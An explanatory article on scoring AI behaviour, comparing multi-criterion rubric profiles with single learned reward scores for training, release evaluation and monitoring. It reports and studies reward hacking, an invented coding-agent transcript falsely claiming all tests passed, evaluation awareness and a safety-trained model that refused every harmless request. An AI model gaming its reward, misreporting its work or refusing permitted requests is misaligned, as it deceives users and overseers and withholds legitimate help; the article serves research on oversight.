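# Decomposed Profiles and Single Learned Scores in the Oversight of AI Behaviour

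## What it means to score AI behaviour with a profile or a single score

Scoring AI behaviour means turning something an AI system wrote or did into a number or a verdict that people can act on. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text. Increasingly, they also work as agents, running code and operating other software over many steps. Some of this work can be checked exactly, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Honesty, tact and respect for a user's instructions can't be checked this way and have to be judged. Because people cannot read millions of transcripts, another model usually does the judging.

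An overseer can ask for either a profile or a single score of an AI's behaviour. A profile has a separate score for each named dimension, such as honesty or helpfulness. A single score is one overall number or preference, given without scores for individual dimensions. Teachers face the same choice when they mark an essay with one grade or a grid of separate marks, and much of the vocabulary below comes from education.

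### What the scores are for

In oversight, a score can serve as the reward in training, as evidence before a release, or as an alarm while the system is in use.

In training, the model writes an answer, a scorer returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores derive from people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic update as a direction of change multiplied by one number for how good the answer was. A profile therefore cannot be used in this training loop until someone chooses an aggregation, a rule that turns the separate scores into one number or decision.

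A pre-release evaluation can report a profile alongside a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, gives both an overall result and findings on particular behaviours. The model did slightly worse than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but the particular findings were mixed. It cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A buyer worried about misuse would draw the opposite lesson from a buyer worried about false reports, and both would need the separate findings to do so.

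Even a score on a named dimension needs careful interpretation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which a judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 on "evaluation awareness". A score of 6 or higher meant that signs inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the figure doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

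An alarm in use has a narrower task, which is to flag behaviour that a person should review. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and went to staff for review, many of them from the company's own deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

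### How a model learns one number from pairs of answers

A reward model is a model trained on human or AI preferences to return one number for an output. Its training data are pairs. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The usual method then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(y_c \mid x)}}{e^{r_\theta(y_c \mid x)} + e^{r_\theta(y_r \mid x)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

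Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $P$ is the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance.

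Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x))$. For a single pair, this loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Developers build the scoring model by taking a language model and attaching a small layer that converts its last internal state into a single number.

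Only differences between scores matter in this formula. As Lambert points out, adding 100 to every score leaves every probability the same. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no natural pass mark.

The calculation also leaves out the annotators' reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many do so, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and a reader cannot tell this from the score. Even the strength of a preference is usually lost, because the common practice is to reduce ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 to "chosen" and "rejected".

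### How a prompted judge gives a verdict

A language model can also score answers from written instructions alone, with no special training. In this literature, a language model that scores another model's output or actions is called a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It describes three set-ups: the judge compares two answers and picks the better, grades one answer by itself, or grades with a reference solution in view. Comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Grading single answers avoids this problem but may miss small differences, and the grades tend to shift when the judge model changes.

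Their comparison prompt lists six qualities for the judge to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge is told to give a short explanation and then one verdict: the first answer, the second, or a tie. This is holistic judging, which means giving one overall verdict, whether or not the judge sees a list of criteria. When the judge sees no criteria, it is called rubric-free judging.

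### From one verdict to a checklist

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts a three-level scale from educational assessment. Holistic scoring gives one overall judgement. Analytic scoring grades each dimension separately, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. Atomic scoring breaks quality into yes-or-no propositions. Each proposition is a criterion, a written requirement that a judge checks, such as "states the emergency referral clearly". A rubric is the list of criteria, usually weighted, that applies to a task. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that Wolfe uses as an example in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, uses atomic scoring. Physicians wrote separate weighted criteria for each conversation, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

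The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ comparable between tasks with rubrics of different lengths. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this formula with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. They set weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation".

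Those weights allow compensation, meaning that points on some criteria can make up for failure on another. Suppose two answers are equal except that one meets an essential item but contains misinformation, while the other misses that item but contains no misinformation. The first answer scores higher, because the essential item counts for 1.0 and the misinformation for only 0.9. The developers may not have intended this result.

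Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation. Developers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but they have no record of what each criterion contributed. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, considers the method less transparent for that reason.

### Two transcripts with the same total

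An invented example shows what a total score can hide. A user asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a payment system that has nine tests. In transcript A, the agent truthfully reports that it could not find the fault and that it ran only two of the tests. In transcript B, the agent repairs the fault and explains how to install the repair. It also ran only two tests, but it tells the user that all nine passed. The weights and scores in the table are also invented.

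| Criterion | Weight | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to install the repair | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports truthfully which tests it ran | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the user what it left unchecked | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, R | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

User A has lost an afternoon, while User B may deploy payment software believing that seven more tests passed. $R$ alone gives a training algorithm no basis for favouring either transcript and gives an overseer no reason to open B first.

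The profile shows the difference, but its reader still has to decide whether a false report disqualifies an answer or only lowers its score, and how many such reports in a thousand would be too many for a release. The weights are also a choice. Raising the weight for truthful reporting from 3 to 4 makes A win by 6/11 to 5/11, while raising the weight for the repair instead makes B win by the same margin.

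### Three distinctions that often run together

Scorers of AI behaviour differ in three separate ways. A scorer may return one number or many. People may or may not be able to see what the score is based on. Developers may have trained the scorer on examples of judgements, or may only have written a prompt for a general-purpose model. All eight combinations are possible, though in debate people tend to associate "single score" with a trained reward model whose grounds are hidden, and "profile" with a prompted judge that works through a readable checklist.

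| Scores | Grounds | Scorer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Opaque | Trained | A Bradley–Terry reward model |
| One | Opaque | Prompted | A judge with instructions to return only a rating from 1 to 10 |
| One | Readable | Trained | A model trained as a judge that writes out its reasons, then one verdict |
| One | Readable | Prompted | The comparison judge of Zheng and colleagues, with its short explanation |
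| Many | Opaque | Trained | A reward model with several named outputs, or a separate reward model for each criterion |
| Many | Opaque | Prompted | A judge that returns bare ratings on several named dimensions |
| Many | Readable | Trained | A model trained to check a rubric item by item and give a reason for each |
| Many | Readable | Prompted | A judge that applies HealthBench's criteria one at a time |

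Some cases do not fit neatly into one row. Under implicit aggregation, a person can read the criteria but not how they are weighed. Written reasons can also mislead. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4, acting as the judge, called the first of two answers more detailed and superior, but preferred the other when their order was swapped. Its explanation did not indicate that the order had determined its choice.

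Most studies vary only one of these distinctions, which limits what their results can show. Gunjal and colleagues compare rewards from the same prompted model with and without a rubric. Their result is evidence about the value of written criteria, but it cannot settle whether a prompted judge with a rubric beats a trained reward model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in score hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the true goal.

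"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house where a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (reward 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0, true value 2), so the score is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the score is not hackable, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A designer who does not know the true values cannot tell whether leaving out a room makes the score hackable. The same problem arises when a rubric is missing a criterion.

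Skalse and colleagues then prove that, once policies may choose at random between actions, any score that ranks policies differently from the true goal is hackable, unless one of the two is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a score counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise it while making the true result worse, whether or not training would find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a score that correlates with the true goal under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leads to a worse true result than the base policy achieves.

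Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a hypothesis about why any score used in training encourages the problem. What people want depends on many features of an answer. A scorer compresses these, so very different behaviours receive the same number, as the two transcripts did. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour takes the least effort to produce, and claiming that nine tests passed is easier than running them. The argument applies to reward models, rubric averages and even automatic checks of a final answer, which a model can satisfy with a guess and invented reasoning. There is less direct evidence on the effect of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%, but calls the comparison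 suggestive because it covers a single family of models.

Advocates of profiles and advocates of single scores disagree on five questions. Which approach agrees better with expert judgement? Do the separate scores measure separate things, or can one fact count several times, as when a single lie lowered transcript B's score on two criteria? Which approach remains more reliable when a model is trained against it? Which is more useful to developers trying to fix a fault? And which handles failures that nobody listed better? Suppose that the agent in transcript B had also copied customers' card numbers into a public folder. The table has no row for that, and we would need evidence to know whether a judge free to give one overall verdict would have marked the agent down for it.

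## The case for scoring several named dimensions

People who favour profiles give four main reasons. A judge can answer a narrow question more reliably than "how good is this?". A total discards information that nobody can recover from it. Developers can reweight separate scores when their priorities change. And anyone affected can read a named criterion and dispute it, which is hard to do with a bare number.

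### Narrow questions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI observe that language models are better at answering narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a whole answer against a long policy. They base this on practical experience and report no measured comparison of the two tasks.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) gives an example of a broad rating going wrong. A user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?". Without a checklist, a large judge model gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of broken fragments in several languages. When the same judge checked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the whole sentence accurately, the correct translation averaged 95.2 and the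 fragments averaged 0. The example was hand-picked, so we can't infer from it how often broad ratings fail this badly.

Narrow questions seem to help people too. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite a project called TICK, in which human raters agreed with each other substantially more often when they had a yes-or-no checklist.

A narrow question still needs a capable judge. Mu and colleagues tested models of four sizes on yes-or-no statements that researchers had labelled by hand. The smallest was right 44% of the time, worse than chance, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 94%.

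### Lost information

The two invented transcripts showed that very different behaviour can receive the same total, and such ties become common as a rubric grows. Ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow 1,024 possible profiles but only 11 totals, and 252 of those profiles share the total of 5 out of 10.

With ordinary weights, different profiles can have the same total, so a single number loses information here. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would give every profile its own total, but each criterion would then outweigh all the lighter ones combined, and few developers would choose to rank answers by such a rigid order of priority. An overseer who keeps the profile can compute any total later without running the judge again.

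### Changing the weights and disputing the criteria

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) built MORLAIF, a trained version of the profile. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, such as factuality, toxicity or conciseness. Williams used these comparisons to train a separate preference model (a type of reward model) for each of 12 principles. A formula then combined the 12 outputs into one reward.

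To find starting weights, Williams fitted the 12 scores to a dataset of human choices. Only the score for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a negative weight. The people who made the choices had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. With separate scores, a developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new comparisons. This slightly reduces agreement with the dataset, which is reasonable if the choices in it wrongly favour flattery. A single reward model trained on the same choices would probably learn the same preference, and it would have no separate weight to change.

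Adjusting the weights saves labelling work but not training. The scores change immediately, but a model trained on the old reward keeps behaving the same way until developers retrain it.

When criteria are written down, readers can dispute them. In one experiment that Mu and colleagues describe, some annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, and favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Readers would have objected immediately to a written criterion asking for a US number, but the rankings didn't state any criterion they could object to.

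For its human safety data, the same team had told annotators to collect varied answers, but only a third of the data on harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer. The model trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test set. The team discovered the problem only after a full training run, and repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50. With written rules, the team could reword a question and rescore everything, though a question often needed several rounds of rewording before it worked.

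### Whether one reward is enough in principle

Some researchers go further and ask whether one number could ever express what people want. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, which they hold can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

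The claim about weighted combinations is correct in that, once someone has fixed the weights, the weighted sum is one number and a model can learn from it. It does not establish who should choose the weights or whether a weighted sum is the right rule.

In 2022, researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps rewards as a list of numbers, published a reply pointing out that a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a model has three possible answers, with invented helpfulness and caution scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If helpfulness has weight $w$ and caution has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced answer. Ranking the answers by the lower of their two scores does select it, because its lower score is 4 and the others' are 0. But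 the lower of two scores is also a single number, so the example rules out only fixed weighted sums, not every single score.

A more fundamental objection is that no single number can represent some priorities on continuous scales, such as wanting privacy to come before helpfulness regardless of the amounts involved. The reply also argues on practical grounds that a self-driving car trained on one fixed mix of speed, comfort and fuel use must be retrained when fuel prices rise, while an agent that tracks the components separately can prepare for several mixes in advance.

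Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They start from a person's preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. Four classical axioms must hold:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
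- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms hold if and only if some utility function ranks all the gambles by their expected value. A fifth axiom covers how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both. With all five, the utility breaks down into rewards for single steps:

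$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Sensible overseers can violate these axioms. An overseer violates completeness if they cannot rank an honest but unkind answer against a kind but evasive one and are not indifferent between them. They violate continuity if they would refuse even the smallest risk of leaked card numbers in return for better answers. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a designer who states a goal as a reward has to give up both incomparable values and values with no common measure.

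A training algorithm has to favour some answers over others, and the people responsible for a release have to decide for or against it, so an overseer with incomplete preferences must settle them by the time of the decision. The theory gives that overseer a reason to keep the separate scores until then, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate or that the list of dimensions is complete. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a result by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that, for any finite fixed set of criteria, some true reward exists that the criteria completely fail to capture. This result counts against a fixed profile as much as it does against scalar rewards, which the survey uses it to criticise.

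### A proposition about judges

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains a result that resembles a mathematical proof that profiles are necessary. Every judge gets two scores. $S$ is the probability that the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, such as a change of formatting. $R$ is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should matter. The test case is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, so changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" should change the verdict. A perfect judge would score (1, 1).

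A useless judge that always returns the same verdict scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores (0, 1). If an overseer combines $S$ and $R$ into a weighted mean, $\lambda S + (1-\lambda)R$, the first judge gets $\lambda$ and the second gets $1-\lambda$. Whatever the weights, at least one of them gets 0.5 or more, so a pass mark below 0.5 always admits a useless judge. The paper's corollary is that no monotone scalar, meaning one that never falls when $S$ or $R$ rises, separates valid judges from degenerate ones.

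That conclusion goes further than the proof supports. An equally weighted average with a pass mark of 0.6 rejects both useless judges and accepts one at (0.8, 0.8). The minimum of the two scores and their harmonic mean, $2SR/(S+R)$, work even better, since both give the useless judges 0 and the good one 0.8. All three rules are monotone. The proof does show that a symmetric rule gives the two useless judges the same score, and that an average gives generous credit to a judge that fails completely on one side.

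The team's measurements make a better case for two scores than the corollary does. Across seven judges and four domains, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. Their average, 0.63, does not show that the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

The same arithmetic applies to model behaviour, because it holds for any two scores between 0 and 1. Suppose one score measures how often a model avoids unsafe content and the other how often it answers harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores (1, 0), which averages to 0.5. The model that Mu and colleagues first trained on human safety data was in this position.

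Other parts of the result do not carry over. A judge at either corner is useless by definition, because a valid judge needs both properties, but a model that scores 1 for honesty and 0 for repairing a fault may still be useful. For example, a coding agent may truthfully report that it could not find the problem. Chen, Chen and their colleagues also prove that $S$ and $R$ can vary independently, by constructing a judge for every pair of values. This doesn't show that honesty and helpfulness vary independently in real models, or that a judge can score them separately.

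### Rule-Based Rewards

Rule-Based Rewards, the method that Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trained a model on small yes-or-no propositions about safety. The team started from a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy set out when the model should refuse briefly, when it should decline with sympathy and when it should comply. The researchers broke this into propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language", and a grader model estimated the probability that each was true of an answer. The total reward was:

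$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability that a proposition is true, or that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal" that combines several propositions, and $w_i$ is its weight. There were 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the kind of response the policy called for.

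To set the weights, the team generated sets of answers whose correct order it already knew. A set might contain a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The team then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, and used them to tune the grader's prompts.

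The team compared the resulting model with one trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety ratings on a scale of 1 to 7. These results come from human evaluators who did not know which model had written each answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
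| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with the rules scored 5.4 F1 points higher than training on human safety ratings, but only 1.3 points higher than helpfulness-only training. The smaller gap could be noise, since the standard errors were 0.7 and 0.8. But F1 is itself a combined score, and here it hides large differences in safety. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI models, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 74% of the time, against 96% with the rules and 99% with human ratings, as measured by a separate moderation model. A developer who could tolerate no unsafe content would therefore choose the model trained on human ratings, which had the lowest F1.

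The method adds its rules to a learned reward model, so this was not a direct comparison between a profile and a single score. Mu and colleagues suggest the same combination for tasks like essay writing, where rules could ban slang while human preferences cover overall coherence.

### Checklists for each instruction

Most requirements other than safety rules depend on the request, so Viswanathan and colleagues generated a new checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, then listed the ways such answers could fail as checklist items and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The team also added an item to every checklist about staying on topic and matching the tone, because early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer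 itself.

The same 72B model scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, the team included the program's result in the average. They then used a weighted average across the items to decide which of two answers was better. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used them to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

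For comparison, the team trained the same 7B model on pairs chosen in four other ways. Two sets came from well-known reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Another came from the 72B judge giving one overall rating, again averaged over 25 samples. For the last set, the judge rated four fixed aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the team averaged the ratings. The first three tests below measure how well a model follows detailed constraints, and the last two are win rates on general requests.

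| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, one overall rating | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, four fixed aspects | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
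| 72B judge, checklist and programs | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five results. The model also met every constraint on 75.3% of FollowBench tasks, up from 71.4%. However, the gain on IFEval depends on lenient scoring and was only 0.1 points under strict scoring.

The paper's title claims too much. Skywork did better on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklist's clear wins came on tests that are themselves lists of constraints, so the training signal and the tests had a similar form. Checklist scores were also worse than Skywork's at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On safety questions, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork's. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

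### What the gains might be due to

Neither study shows that splitting the judgement into parts caused the improvement. Mu and colleagues did not ask their grader for a single rating under the whole policy, so the advantage over human ratings may come from the grader or from the carefully constructed examples. In the checklist study, the comparison with reward models changes several things at once. The judge had 72 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for Skywork and 8 billion for ArmoRM. ArmoRM also combines several rewards, so it is not a pure example of a single score.

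The judge with one overall rating is a fairer comparison, because it is the same model with a nearly identical prompt. It made all five results worse, while the checklist made all five better, and a stronger judge cannot explain that difference. But the checklist also brought in extra information, since its author had seen examples of weak answers. When the team wrote checklists from the instruction alone, InFoBench still rose to 84.3, but IFEval fell slightly below the starting model and the FollowBench score in the table barely moved. The programs account for 1.5 of the 3.9 points gained in the share of FollowBench tasks with every constraint met, which was 73.8% without them.

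Extra computation is harder to rule out as the cause of the gains. With 25 samples per item, a five-item checklist takes 125 scores per answer, while the overall rating takes 25. Scoring the whole dataset this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors. Using five samples per item cut the time to 40 hours and would bring a five-item checklist down to 25 scores, the same as the overall rating. The gains on IFEval and InFoBench remained with five samples, which suggests that extra sampling was not the main cause on those benchmarks. The gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

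Williams comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of scores, because both sides of the comparison used trained preference models. Crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 12 principle-level scores to the same model trained with one general score. Because averaging several models can help by itself, Williams included a control with 12 general preference models, and attributes the benefit mainly to the decomposition. In a test on a small model, every way of combining the principle-level scores gave much better results than a single preference model, and the differences between the combinations were indistinguishable from noise. But the advantage shrank as the models grew, and Williams expects it may be smaller still for the most capable ones.

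The missing experiment would run a strong judge twice with the same information and amount of computation, once to score each criterion and once to give a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues made part of this comparison in their work on rubric rewards, testing both separate checks and a single rating from a judge shown the whole rubric.

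## The case for one learned score

People who favour a single learned score agree that quality has many parts, but they doubt that anyone can list and weight those parts as well as a model can learn them from thousands of judgements. Their five arguments concern tacit knowledge, interactions between qualities, the judge's attention, cost, and how easily a single judge benefits from a better underlying model.

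### Quality that people recognise but cannot describe

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced editor, for example, may reliably pick the better of two opening paragraphs but, when asked why, say only that it flows. Adding "flows well" to a rubric would not help much, because the judge would still have to work out what the editor meant. But if the editor marks the better paragraph in a few thousand pairs, a reward model can learn to reproduce those choices without anyone having to explain them.

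Preference data gives this argument some support. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used software to find readable features, such as "uses emojis", that distinguish the two answers in a pair. It then compared these features with the reasons annotators had written for 5,000 choices. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. People's stated reasons therefore carry information, but about two in five matched none of the active features, in some cases because the reasons were too brief.

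Liu and Wang (2026) provide a second piece of evidence in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained a model to write criteria for each instruction, then trained it further with a reward whenever its criteria led a fixed judge to choose the answer preferred in the data. The criteria became better at predicting preferences and less like the ones experts had written.

We would expect this if experts leave out part of what makes an answer good, but also if the preferences depended partly on things no expert would defend, such as length or flattery. An editor's sense of rhythm and a tired annotator's liking for long answers both appear in the training data as patterns of choice, and nothing in the preference pairs distinguishes them. The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore strongest where there is independent evidence that the people doing the ranking are good at it.

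### Qualities that change each other's value

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take. Detail improves a true answer but makes a false one worse, because a precise wrong dose is easier to follow than a vague one. Here $t$ is 1 if the answer is true, and $d$ is 1 if it is detailed.

| Answer | $t$ | $d$ | Correct rank | $1 + t - d + 2td$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and detailed | 1 | 1 | 1st | 3 |
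| True and brief | 1 | 0 | 2nd | 2 |
| False and brief | 0 | 0 | 3rd | 1 |
| False and detailed | 0 | 1 | 4th | 0 |

A weighted sum gives each answer the score $w_t t + w_d d$. Ranking the first answer above the second requires a positive $w_d$, but ranking the third above the fourth requires a negative one, so no choice of weights ranks all four correctly. A reward model can learn the right order from pairs of answers if the annotators notice which answers are false, because a neural network isn't limited to adding up its inputs.

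Supporters of profiles reply that this is easy to fix. Adding a product term, $2td$, as in the last column, ranks all four answers correctly. A gate also helps. It requires an answer to pass one criterion before another counts, though a gate that only ignores detail in false answers leaves the bottom two tied. The interaction could also be written into the rubric by replacing "detailed" with "gives accurate detail" and "gives false detail".

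But someone must first know to add the term. Twenty criteria form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the criteria in any of these might interact. A sensible general rule can still miss the interaction that matters. Liu and Wang's scorer ranks answers by how many mandatory requirements they meet and uses graded qualities only to break ties. If truth is mandatory and detail is graded, that rule places the false, detailed answer above the false, brief one.

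The example proves that weighted sums can fail, but not that they often do. Williams found no clear difference between ways of combining principle-level scores on a small model, so interactions between those principles may not have mattered much.

### What a list tells the judge to ignore

A judge that marks five criteria gives no credit or penalty for anything else. These omissions can be systematic. Many methods generate criteria by comparing sample answers, and Liu and Wang point out that such criteria may omit any requirement that all the samples met or all of them missed. For example, if every sample was in the user's language, the criteria may not mention language, and a model trained on them would not be penalised for answering in a different one.

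The argument applies to judges that score only the listed items. A judge that sees the criteria but gives one overall verdict can still consider other things, and experiments suggest that the criteria help it. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, a June 2025 benchmark in which most tasks require picking the one good answer from four. Adding one sentence about what mattered in each category raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 71.7% to 74.7%. Accuracy rose 12 points in mathematics, while the changes in factuality and focus were within the noise.

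Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured how closely small judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that they used as the standard. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After training on the larger model's scores, the same judge reached 87.8 without rubrics and 89.7 with them. The larger model had written the rubrics, which probably inflated their benefit, yet they added little after training.

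### Cost

Marking 30 criteria in separate calls means sending the transcript to the judge 30 times. Putting them all in one call saves most of the reading, but the judge still has to write 30 verdicts. The work of human labelling is harder to reduce. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts named qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. It calls labelling every quality for every pair of responses "expensive and infeasible", and its method collects only the most informative labels.

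A single sampled verdict is cheap but noisy. When GPT-5.4 scored each answer once, the top score was tied in 20.4% of Lail and Markham's cases, and they counted every tie as an error. Averaging eight scores cut ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy to 81.5%, at five times the cost. The best result, 85.8%, came from a smaller model with eight scores and the one-sentence criterion, at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score. Scoring this way is therefore cheaper than using a long checklist, although the best cheap judge used several verdicts and some written guidance.

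### Better models, same prompt

When a stronger model comes out, the developer of a prompted judge with no rubric can switch to it and keep the same prompt, without writing new criteria. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that moving from an 8-billion to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 67.5% to 73.2%, but only from 61.1% to 61.5% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers.

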